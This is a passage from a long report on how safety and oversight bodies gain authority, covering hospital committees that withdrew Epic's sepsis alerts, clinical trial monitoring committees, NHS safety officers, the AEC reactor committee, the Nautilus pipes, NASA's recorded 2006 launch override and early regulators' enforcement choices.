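Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that some health systems now design the off switch before launch. The August 2026 framework suggests agreeing in advance on what would prompt a review, such as more false alarms, missed cases or worse performance for some groups of patients. These are if-then commitments, and a hospital should find them easier to keep than an AI company does, because it seldom depends on the model for income.

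### Michigan switches off its sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic hospital records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert if the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis model's alerts after its AI committee decided to stop using the model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter co-written by the committee's chair, explains that the pandemic had changed the patient population, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many patients now had a fever because of COVID-19, and the model produced spurious alerts.

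*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers then counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, comparing the third week before each system's first case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

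These figures confirm the nurses' complaint about the number of alerts, but some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They point out that even accurate alerts can hinder overwhelmed staff, and that hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

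The committee acted within weeks, which is fast for any safety body. It could get facts from the nurses instead of relying on the vendor, and its chair could analyse the model himself. But no public account describes a department that wanted to keep the alerts on. If nobody did, the decision was uncontested, and we can learn little from it about what the committee could have done against an owner determined to keep them on.

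Michigan later resumed live alerts from the same version of the model, before changing to a newer one in November 2024. Its reasons for resuming them are not public. A committee that switches off a model because of a pandemic may sensibly switch it on again afterwards, and hospitals have a reason to want such a tool because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates. But by the time the alerts resumed, Michigan's own researchers had published a test, unrelated to the pandemic, in which the model performed very poorly.

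### What the outside test found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records from before COVID-19. The records covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%, and the researchers checked whether the model's scores had risen in time.

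They measured overall accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It still flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case.

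Doctors were already treating many of the patients the model caught. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about four a week, and flagged some 38 patients for each of them. A committee deciding whether to keep the alerts would have had to weigh those four patients a week against the time nurses spent on the others, and reasonable clinicians could disagree about the answer. The alerts could have helped at most those 183 patients, and fewer if staff did not act on every warning.

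Part of the gap between the two AUC figures came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. A model trained this way learns to predict what doctors have already begun to suspect. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. A later Michigan study supported his criticism. The model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024).

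### Epic's answer and its second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Its main objection was that the researchers had not first tuned the model to their own hospital. In 2022 Epic addressed this objection by releasing a second version that each hospital can train on its own records. The new version also uses a clinical definition of sepsis, which addressed one of the researchers' main complaints.

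The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with a threshold set in each to catch 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts for each case within the next 12 hours | Sepsis cases with no reliable score before onset |
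|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 35 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 26 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 22 | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 21 | 20% |

On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The last column is included because the new version needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour, and some patients already have sepsis by then. The score that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a threshold copied from one hospital could be badly wrong at another.

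The results may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because it was already running when the researchers collected their data. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that then count as evidence of sepsis. The choice of measure also matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study from June 2026, found an AUC of 0.86 for whole hospital stays but only 0.62 for individual predictions, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Nurses respond to individual alerts, so the AUC of 0.62 is closer to their experience.

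Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model saves lives. The evidence on this is better for other sepsis models. At UC San Diego, researchers reported about 17% fewer sepsis deaths after the hospital introduced a model called COMPOSER, although they compared the periods before and after and did not randomize patients.

More than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first version in August 2025, over four years after the critical study and almost three after the replacement came out. A committee's decision to withdraw a model applies only in its own hospital, and other hospitals can ignore it or may never hear of it. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions side by side without sending alerts to staff, but could not because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. This is good evidence that a model also becomes harder to remove once clinicians have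 organised their work around it, as Pierson's account of path dependence would predict.

### Why companies obey data monitoring committees

Medicine has an older safety body that can only advise, the *data monitoring committee*. It reviews a clinical trial's results while the trial is running and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. Its members are usually a few doctors and a statistician with no stake in the treatment. The sponsor, often a drug company, makes the decision but usually follows the committee's advice. The committee has about as much formal power as Axon's ethics board had.

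The idea goes back to the 1967 Greenberg Report, which a group led by the statistician Bernard Greenberg wrote for the US National Heart Institute. It recommended that large trials have a way to stop early and that outside experts advise on stopping, since investigators who have spent years on a trial are poor judges of whether to end it. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of five treatments for men who had survived heart attacks, set up a monitoring committee in 1968. By 1973 the project had dropped three of the five treatments because they seemed to do harm or no good.

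Sponsors usually follow the advice mainly because the committee has seen data that they haven't. In a typical trial, only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports can compare the patients on the drug with those who are not on it. The sponsor isn't shown the comparison because knowing it could bias the trial. The committee therefore has most of the real authority, even though the formal authority belongs to the sponsor.

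The two sides also agree on the rules before anyone knows the results. Checking the data repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. A useless drug with a 5% chance of looking effective in one test has about a 14% chance of looking effective in at least one of five tests during the trial. Statisticians therefore set a much stricter standard for early results, such as requiring a result that a useless drug would produce less than 0.1% of the time. A sponsor that accepted this standard in advance has little reason to object when the data meet it.

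If the sponsor ignored the advice, doctors could stop enrolling patients, hospital ethics boards could withdraw their approval, and regulators could halt the trial or distrust its results. In March 2021 the committee monitoring AstraZeneca's American vaccine trial objected that the company had announced outdated results. A government institute that supported the trial made the objection public, and AstraZeneca lowered its efficacy figure from 79% to 76% that week. The reviewers of DeepMind's health business also gave independent advice, but the company did not need their approval to sell anything.

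A recommendation to stop often causes less conflict than people might expect, because a company gains little by continuing to test a drug that is killing people. The advice is harder to accept when a treatment is already popular. In 1989 a trial's monitoring committee recommended stopping two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that doctors commonly prescribed to suppress irregular heartbeats. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. Doctors had seen the drugs steady their patients' heartbeats but could not see the extra deaths without a comparison group.

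Most hospital AI committees don't have a comparison group either. They can count alerts and missed cases but can't easily tell whether patients would do better without the model. A hospital could find out by introducing the model on randomly chosen wards first, which would give its committee some of the advantages of a monitoring committee.

Monitoring committees also count against the claim that a body's first conflict fixes its power. Each one usually disbands when its trial ends, and many never have a serious conflict. Sponsors listen to new committees with no record because the trial's rules and the people who rely on its results give their advice weight. The trials of the 1970s may have helped establish that custom, but a new committee does not have to win a conflict of its own to benefit from it.

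### The NHS clinical safety officer

In England, two national standards give a similar job to individuals. DCB0129 covers companies that make health software, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. Under both, the organisation must appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a registered health professional trained in managing clinical risk. The officer keeps a log of the ways the software could harm patients and approves the safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

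The requirement puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which needs a safety case before it starts to use the software. It also makes a named officer responsible. The officer could lose their professional registration over serious misconduct, so they have a reason to resist a manager who wants a quick signature. But the organisation that pays the officer also wants the software, and its senior management decides whether to go ahead. A hospital can also leave the officer so little time for the job that they sign documents somebody else wrote.

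The standards have legal force, but people still get round them. In June 2025 NHS England warned that doctors were widely using non-compliant AI tools to write up consultations. A doctor can start using such software on a phone, without a purchase or installation that would alert the safety officer. Strictly speaking, these doctors are bypassing the standards, though most of them probably didn't think they were overruling anyone.

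### How much American hospitals test

American hospitals have no equivalent legal requirement, but many have set up committees. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it. Department leaders were accountable at 60%, so at many hospitals the people likely to own a model also help evaluate it.

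Testing has become more common. Nong and colleagues (2025), in a study of 2023 data that MedTech Dive summarised, found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data. For 2024, Chang and colleagues report the following:

| Type of check | Any models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% |

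Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of those invited answered the survey. Depending on the check, between 15% and 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital performed it. The survey did not ask what happened when a model failed, so a hospital that tests every model but never removes one would still score well in this table.

### Refusals, withdrawals and overrides

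There seem to be no national figures on how often committees refuse or withdraw a model. The best published count comes from a single large health system. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports that the system's governance process had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. The paper uses "retirement" for models the hospital no longer needed, and explicitly excludes removal for errors or poor performance. The record therefore contains one refusal and no withdrawals for safety reasons. The committee may have been lenient, or departments may have brought it only good proposals.

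Hospitals do drop AI tools. Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of cancer registry software that was only about 80% accurate (Bruce, 2026, *The pilot we killed*). Other health systems abandoned tools that patients ignored or that Epic's own products had made redundant (Bruce, 2026, *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*). In these accounts, technology executives explain why a product was not worth keeping, and none describes a committee taking a tool away from a department that wanted it.

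It is equally unclear who can override a committee. In most hospitals, the chief executive or chief medical officer presumably delegates power to the committee and can take it back. Overlapping responsibilities add to the uncertainty. At 74% of the hospitals in the 2024 survey, more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter had four. A department head who gets a "no" from the AI committee may be able to ask a senior executive or the committee that oversees clinical software instead.

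In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and clinical group, published national guidance with seven elements of responsible AI use. The guidance recommends that hospitals adopt written policies and assign named people to enforce them, according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025). Robertson and Cohen add that it recommends a multidisciplinary governance committee and tests on local patients.

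Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is not binding. In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certificate, also voluntary, that covers the organisation and does not approve individual tools (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to earn one. A committee could cite the certificate in an argument with a department head, but the hospital would lose little by giving it up. Losing ordinary accreditation would matter far more, because most hospitals use it to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, but the Joint Commission has not made the AI guidance a condition of accreditation.

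No published study appears to follow hospital AI committees from their first refusal onwards. Most research on them proposes ways they should work. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review from June 2026, screened more than 9,000 records and found 19 frameworks, but only six of the documents were based on primary research. Hospitals would still be a good place to test whether first decisions matter, because hundreds of similarly designed committees have started work within a few years of each other, and many judge the same Epic models. Researchers could compare what departments submitted before and after the first refusal, and check whether it mattered if the hospital's leaders had upheld that refusal.

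## Overruled on the record: nuclear power and spaceflight

Hospital AI committees are too new to show how a first refusal affects their later power. Nuclear power and spaceflight have had safety bodies for much longer. A US committee that reviews reactors lost a dispute in 1956 and gained legal standing the next year. The US Navy's reactor programme went to great trouble to replace suspect pipes in 1954 and later became extremely powerful. At NASA, the chief engineer and the safety chief opposed a shuttle launch in 2006 and were overruled, but they kept their jobs and apparently their influence.

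NASA's decision is a good example of a *recorded override*, one that leaves a record of the objection, the reasons for rejecting it and who made the decision. The 1956 decision also left a record, but officials tried to keep it from the public.

### The reactor near Detroit

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to promote civilian nuclear power as well as regulate it. *Controlling the Atom*, a history Mazuzan and Walker wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, describes a persistent effort to protect the public without imposing rules that would slow the industry. The AEC relied on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time outside experts, for advice on hazards.

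The experts already had some influence. According to Idaho National Laboratory, their predecessors advised the AEC in the late 1940s to build its experimental reactors at a remote site rather than at an existing laboratory. The AEC chose the Idaho desert. If that advice went against the wishes of some AEC laboratories, the 1956 dispute was not the first contested decision.

In January 1956 a consortium led by Walker Cisler of the Detroit Edison power company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, 29 miles from Detroit. AEC staff called the increase in scale over existing breeders unprecedented. Two months earlier, part of the core of the AEC's experimental breeder in Idaho had melted within seconds when an operator misunderstood an order and shut the reactor down too slowly.

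The committee wrote to the AEC on 6 June that it lacked the information to be confident that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It doubted that experiments would settle the matter before the planned opening. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the committee, was fairly optimistic about the known problems but worried about surprises, which might be "matters of apparently trivial detail". He thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazards and leave the AEC to decide how much risk to accept.

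The AEC's staff agreed with the committee about the problems but expected the company to solve them in time. In July the company promised to do many of the tests the committee wanted. A construction permit would not allow the company to run the reactor, and Commissioner Harold Vance argued that waiting for certainty might hold up an important programme. On 1 August the commissioners approved a conditional permit by three votes to one. Their chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told Congress in June that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August.

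The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, did not think the AEC had overridden it. He told the other members that the AEC had tied the project to further research, and called this "temporarily a happy solution". This was a gain for the committee, but a regulator finds it harder to refuse a licence for a finished reactor than for a planned one, as two Supreme Court justices pointed out in 1961 when they dissented from a ruling that upheld the permit.

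### How the defeat led to a law

The AEC did not publish the committee's report or reveal that its vote was split. But the dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray, had already read the report's conclusions to a congressional subcommittee in June, mainly to argue for more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. The AEC offered Anderson the report if he would keep it confidential, and he sent it back. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. It released the report in October, after three trade unions had challenged the permit.

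Officials had respectable reasons for secrecy. Harold Price, who ran licensing, expected experts to write less candidly if the public could read their reports. Commissioner Willard Libby feared that good scientists would refuse to serve if their individual positions became public. When the AEC asked the committee's members in November, they agreed to let the Joint Committee see some reports, but most did not want this to become routine.

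In December the AEC moved to permit two small reactors without the committee's review, promising to consult it before they began operating. This could be an early sign that the AEC submitted fewer cases after overruling the committee, or it could have been normal for reactors of that size.

Anderson introduced a bill in March 1957 to prevent such omissions for power and test reactors. It would make the committee a statutory body, require it to review every application for such a reactor and make its reports public. The AEC opposed all of this, but it badly wanted another law that would have the government cover much of the damage from a nuclear accident. General Electric had told Congress that it would stop work on a power station in Illinois without that protection. Anderson persuaded his colleagues to combine the two bills, and the AEC accepted. President Eisenhower signed the combined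 bill on 2 September 1957. By November the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was reporting under the new law on a test reactor in Ohio, in *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957).

The committee still had no veto. Representative Chet Holifield proposed that an unfavourable report should prevent the AEC from issuing a licence, but the House rejected this overwhelmingly.

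Murray's disclosure was probably essential, because the AEC considered such reports internal and had not told the Joint Committee about this one. Anderson's help was also essential. He could propose a law and had several motives for doing so, including a feud with Strauss and his party's preference for publicly owned power stations. The accident insurance bill helped, but Anderson might have succeeded without it, since the House usually passed whatever the Joint Committee recommended. He was also lucky that Congress had failed to pass an earlier version of the insurance bill in July 1956, just before the AEC issued the permit. If it had passed, the AEC would have had much less reason to give way in 1957.

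In 2025, OpenAI's safety committee also gained power as part of a wider bargain. The AEC case is stronger evidence that a defeat can lead to more formal power, because the permit dispute prompted Anderson's investigation, which produced the bill.

The committee also gained some influence over how the Detroit reactor started up. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) shows that it had asked for a gradual start-up in 1956 and that in October 1962 it was reviewing an application to run the reactor at no more than one megawatt of heat, a small fraction of its planned power.

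The law has protected the committee for nearly 70 years, and although a president can shrink it, only Congress can abolish it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum required by statute, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues (White House, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). Edwin Lyman, a critic of the order, told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had recently added members to deal with new reactor designs and would now have to shed them. The committee was still operating in January 2026, when it elected new leaders and announced a new member (NRC, 2026).

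### The steam pipes on the *Nautilus*

Captain Hyman Rickover, who soon became an admiral, created Naval Reactors, the organisation that develops nuclear propulsion for the US Navy. Its first ship was the submarine *Nautilus*. In September 1954, a steam pipe outside the reactor burst during dockside tests. Time's *Armed Forces* reported that the shipbuilder, Electric Boat, had mixed up the seamless pipe the design required with weaker welded pipe, both in its warehouses and in the ship.

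Henry Nardone, a project officer on the *Nautilus*, recalled in the U.S. Navy's *USS Nautilus Plankowner Shares Experience Working on Boat, with Rickover* (2014) that nobody could tell the two kinds of pipe apart without destroying the pipe. Workers therefore replaced every pipe in the engine room. Rickover usually gets credit for this decision, though the acting chief of the Navy's Bureau of Ships announced the work. He expected a delay of at least three months, according to a newspaper report reprinted in theleansubmariner's *What's that hissing sound* (2024).

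The work took much effort but little time. The team had hoped to finish the ship by 1 January 1955. The reactor reached full power on 3 January, and the *Nautilus* went to sea two weeks later.

This was an unusual victory for a safety body because Rickover was also the owner. He was responsible for delivering the submarine, and any delay would have given his many enemies in the Navy an argument against him. Like the chain store in Kreps and Wilson's model, he bore the losses from his own fights. Electric Boat had caused the problem, so it was in a weak position to object.

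Rickover was already powerful before the pipe burst. In 1953 the Navy's engineers tried to force him to retire by refusing to promote him to admiral. The Senate held up the Navy's whole list of promotions until the Navy Secretary ordered a special selection board, which promoted him. The foreword to *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) calls Congress "the real source of his power". The pipe episode may therefore have reflected power he already had.

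The foreword also gives some evidence that Rickover's decisions changed how other people behaved. Its writer, a former submarine captain and self-described devotee of Rickover, recalls that he had finished work torn out on "mere suspicion" many times in the early days, before people learned how intolerant he was of careless work. This resembles how reputation works in Kreps and Wilson's model. But contractors learned from a series of such decisions, and Rickover controlled the money for their next contracts, so the *Nautilus* alone cannot explain their behaviour.

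Rickover's strictness about suspect pipes apparently had little effect on people in the Navy who did not answer to him. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard, and Navy investigators thought a seawater pipe had probably failed. Rickover did not control the seawater pipes. About 14% of the 145 pipe joints tested at the shipyard had been below standard, but the Navy sent the ship to sea without testing the others.

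Naval Reactors outlasted Rickover, who left in 1982. An executive order that year gave his successors eight-year terms and kept their authority over the design and operation of naval reactors. Congress put the order into law two years later. By then the programme had a long safety record and strong support in Congress, which probably matter much more to its standing than anything that happened in 1954.

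### Two votes against a shuttle launch

Investigators later cited Naval Reactors as a model for NASA. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A 1.67-pound piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank at launch and made a hole in the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs, to set technical requirements and approve every exception to them. NASA gave this role to its chief engineer and then, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, spread it among more of its engineers.

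A serious test came in June 2006, as NASA prepared to launch the shuttle *Discovery* on mission STS-121. The fuel tank had 37 foam-covered fittings called ice-frost ramps. The largest piece of foam known to have come off one weighed 0.09 pounds, but according to computer models, a piece of up to 0.2 pounds might come off. NASA's engineers rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning they expected a disastrous impact at some point if NASA flew about 100 missions with that design.

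Kestenbaum (2006) reported that about 20 senior officials voted at the flight readiness review and that two, chief engineer Chris Scolese and chief safety officer Bryan O'Connor, voted "no go." They wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a propulsion group that also considered the risk unacceptable.

Griffin had several reasons to launch. A redesigned ramp had lost a large chunk of foam in a wind tunnel, while the old design had shed only a little, so waiting might not produce a safer tank soon. The shuttles were due to retire in 2010, and NASA needed them to finish the International Space Station. If foam damaged *Discovery*, its crew could stay on the station until another shuttle fetched them. Griffin accepted that NASA might lose the vehicle, and said he would try to end the shuttle programme if it did,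 according to Spaceflight Now.

The rescue plan had an obvious weakness, since the rescue shuttle would have the same ramps. O'Connor acknowledged this, but he and Scolese agreed with Griffin that the crew could return safely. Both men explain in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) that they wrote by hand on the official launch certificate that they were "no go" but did not object to proceeding.

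O'Connor had a sensible explanation for this apparent contradiction. He thought the head of the agency had the right to accept a risk this large, but the shuttle programme's managers did not. His vote did not stop the launch, but it made Griffin take responsibility for the risk instead of the managers whose schedule was at stake. Griffin had already made his preference clear in April, so the vote may not have changed who decided in practice, but it made his responsibility hard to deny.

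*Discovery* launched on 4 July and returned safely. The shuttles flew 20 more missions before they retired in 2011 and lost no more crews.

### What happened to the two offices

Neither man seems to have suffered for his vote. O'Connor remained safety chief until 2011. Scolese became NASA's third-ranking official in 2007 and was acting administrator for part of 2009. New rules in 2007 confirmed separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, funded them separately from the projects they checked, and set out how a dissenter could take a disagreement up to the administrator.

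NASA had been working on these reforms since the *Columbia* inquiry, so the 2006 votes did little to bring them about. Congress and the press were also watching NASA closely, so punishing a safety official for dissenting would have been awkward three years after the accident killed seven astronauts.

The best later evidence that the offices had real authority comes from February 2009, when a readiness review postponed the next shuttle flight, STS-119, because engineers could not yet show that a broken valve would do no serious harm. The shuttle launched in March, after more analysis. Engineers evidently still thought objecting was worthwhile after being overruled in 2006. But Scolese was running the agency by then, and his unusual sympathy for such objections may explain the postponement better than the strength of the offices does.

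### Open and hidden overrides

The 2006 decision differed from the AEC's, and even more from the GPT-4 test in India, which reportedly bypassed the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

| | NASA, 2006 | AEC, 1956 | Bing test in India, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety body's objection | Written on the launch certificate, public within days | Written, but withheld for four months | None, because the board reportedly never received the case |
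| Reasons for going ahead | The administrator explained them to reporters | In internal staff papers | Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 |
| Who decided | Griffin, by name | Three commissioners, whose split with the fourth the AEC left out of its announcement | Not publicly known |

Recording an override can protect the safety standard being overridden. Griffin thought the engineers had rated the ramps too severely, but he left the rating in place when he launched, and *Discovery* became the first shuttle to fly with a risk formally classed as unacceptable. This helps prevent the normalisation of deviance, because anyone who wanted to launch the next shuttle could see that Griffin had made an exception, and why.

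Naming the decision-maker also makes an override riskier for that person. If *Discovery* had been lost, everyone would have known whom to blame. That risk is smaller when a group votes, and it disappears if nobody admits to making the decision.

Hiding an override can also damage the people who hide it. The AEC had a reasonable case for a conditional permit, and McCullough was content with it. By withholding the report, the AEC made a technical disagreement look like a cover-up and gave Anderson an argument for opening the whole licensing process.

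Recording objections also has drawbacks. Experts may soften their written advice, as Price feared, or object routinely to protect themselves from blame. O'Connor and Scolese's double statement would have protected them from blame whatever happened to *Discovery*, even if that was not why they wrote it. And if a chief executive signs such a statement before every launch, it becomes a formality and employees learn that objections never stop anything. A board that wanted to prevent this could count the overrides and ask for an explanation if they increased.

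### Learning from a lucky outcome

A successful launch can make the people who opposed it look foolish, and managers may take the next objection less seriously. But one success is very weak evidence about a rare danger. Suppose "probable" meant a 50% chance of catastrophic damage over 100 flights. The chance would be about 0.7% on any one flight and about 11% over the 17 or so flights NASA still planned. Even if Scolese and O'Connor were right about the risk, *Discovery* had a better than 99% chance of completing its flight without such damage.

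Bad outcomes can mislead people too. On 5 October 1966 the reactor near Detroit partly melted after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant. Brooks had been right that a trivial detail might cause a serious surprise. But the accident injured nobody, and the AEC's staff could say they had been right to expect the public to be safe. It was also much milder than the ones that had worried the committee most, so it did not show whether the containment building would have withstood one of those.

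A written record is better to learn from than the outcome, because it contains predictions that people can check separately. After *Discovery*'s launch, engineers could compare the foam that came off the ramps with their estimate of up to 0.2 pounds. A larger piece would have been a reason to stop flying even if it had missed the shuttle.

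## Regulators' early enforcement choices

The experts who advised the Atomic Energy Commission could object to the reactor near Detroit but not stop it. A regulator with enforcement powers can order a company to stop, though the company can ask a court to overturn the order. A defeat in court can hurt a regulator more than a single override hurts an internal committee, because other judges may follow the ruling and other companies' lawyers will cite it.

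New agencies rarely have enough staff to pursue everyone who may be breaking the rules, so their leaders must choose whom to pursue first, which law to accuse them of breaking, and whether to rely on an argument no court has yet accepted. Companies study these enforcement choices for signs of what the agency will tolerate.

### A hard precedent or a safe win

An agency can begin with a case against an obvious fraud, using a legal theory that courts have accepted for decades. It will probably win, but companies doing something more debatable will learn little from the case. Or the agency can bring a case that would settle a disputed question for a whole industry, and risk losing.

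Suppose 40 companies could profit from a practice that a new agency considers illegal. Nobody knows whether a court would agree, so 20 of them avoid it as a precaution. If the agency sues one of the others and wins, all 40 will avoid it. If the agency loses, only five will. With an even chance of winning, the agency can expect 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5 companies to avoid the practice, slightly more than the 20 that already do. With a 40% chance, it can expect only 19. On these invented figures, the agency should sue only if its chance of winning is above about 43%, because below that the threat of a lawsuit deters more companies than a lawsuit would be expected to.

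Many agencies avoid the risk of losing in court by settling. The company accepts restrictions, usually without admitting that it broke the law, and both sides save the expense of a trial. But because no court has approved the agency's legal theory, the next company can still contest it, and the agency's next leaders can abandon it.

### Carpenter on reputation

Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) gives the fullest account of how agencies gain power beyond what their statutes grant. It examines why American politicians between 1862 and 1928 let some departments make policy largely on their own. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture had convinced people that they could do things nobody else could, and they had supporters in many groups, so politicians found them politically risky to oppose. The Interior Department had no such reputation and never gained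 the same freedom.

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), divides an agency's reputation into four parts: whether it gets results, whether it protects the people it is supposed to protect, whether it has the expertise, and whether it follows fair procedures. This is broader than reputation in Kreps and Wilson's model, which is only a belief about someone's willingness to fight. Carpenter's agencies also have several audiences, including companies, judges, scientists and voters, and an action that impresses one can alienate another.

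Carpenter shows that FDA reviewers were already demanding better evidence from drug companies during the 1950s, before the victory that appears to have created the agency's lasting power. In that case, the FDA's most famous, a newly hired reviewer named Frances Kelsey refused from 1960 to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Her refusal made the reviewers' practice famous, and in 1962 Congress strengthened the agency's powers by writing much of that practice into law.

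Reputation is hard to measure separately from power, which is a weakness of the theory. A historian who already knows which agencies succeeded can easily find signs that people admired them.

### The chemist and the referee board

The FDA's predecessor was the Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, which enforced the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Its chief, Harvey Wiley, had campaigned for the law for years. He was a hero to women's clubs and newspapers, partly because of his "Poison Squad", young men who volunteered to eat food preservatives so he could record how ill they became.

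The government's first prosecution of a drug seller under the law was a safe case. In 1908 a jury convicted Robert Harper, who sold a headache remedy called Cuforhedake Brane-Fude, and the judge fined him $700. Wiley was less cautious about food. He wanted to ban sodium benzoate, which many ketchup makers used as a preservative, and to restrict the sulphur dioxide that Californian growers used on dried fruit. He also opposed saccharin and quarrelled with the makers of blended whisky.

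Harvey Wiley could not prosecute anyone himself, because cases went through the Secretary of Agriculture, James Wilson. In 1908 Wilson, with President Theodore Roosevelt's backing, appointed a Referee Board of five outside scientists to decide which additives were harmful. Its chairman, Ira Remsen, had helped discover saccharin. In January 1909 the board found small amounts of sodium benzoate harmless, and Wilson allowed companies to use it if they listed it on the label.

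Wiley lost on expertise, the part of his reputation that mattered most in that dispute. His study of volunteers had no separate comparison group, and the board's members were at least as eminent as he was. The board was probably right, since the FDA still allows small amounts of sodium benzoate in food. Wiley resigned in 1912, and his successor, Carl Alsberg, preferred to work with companies.

Historians disagree about the effect of the defeat. In *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law* (1929), Wiley blamed the Referee Board for ruining the law. Clayton Coppin and Jack High, in *The Politics of Purity* (1999), portray him as an empire builder whose choice of targets favoured some companies over their competitors. They see resistance to him as a natural response to how he used his power. The statute was also weak, because it made the government prove harm after a product was on sale.

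The agency eventually recovered from the defeat, but it took a disaster and a new law. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. In 1938, thirty years after the Referee Board, Congress shifted the burden of proof to companies by requiring them to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

### Ruckelshaus chooses his targets

William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wanted to show the public quickly that the new agency would act. Within about ten days of the EPA's opening on 2 December 1970, he told a meeting of city officials in Atlanta that Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit had 180 days to deal with their sewage or face a lawsuit. The agency then turned to large companies. Union Carbide threatened to lay off hundreds of workers at a plant in Ohio but eventually complied.

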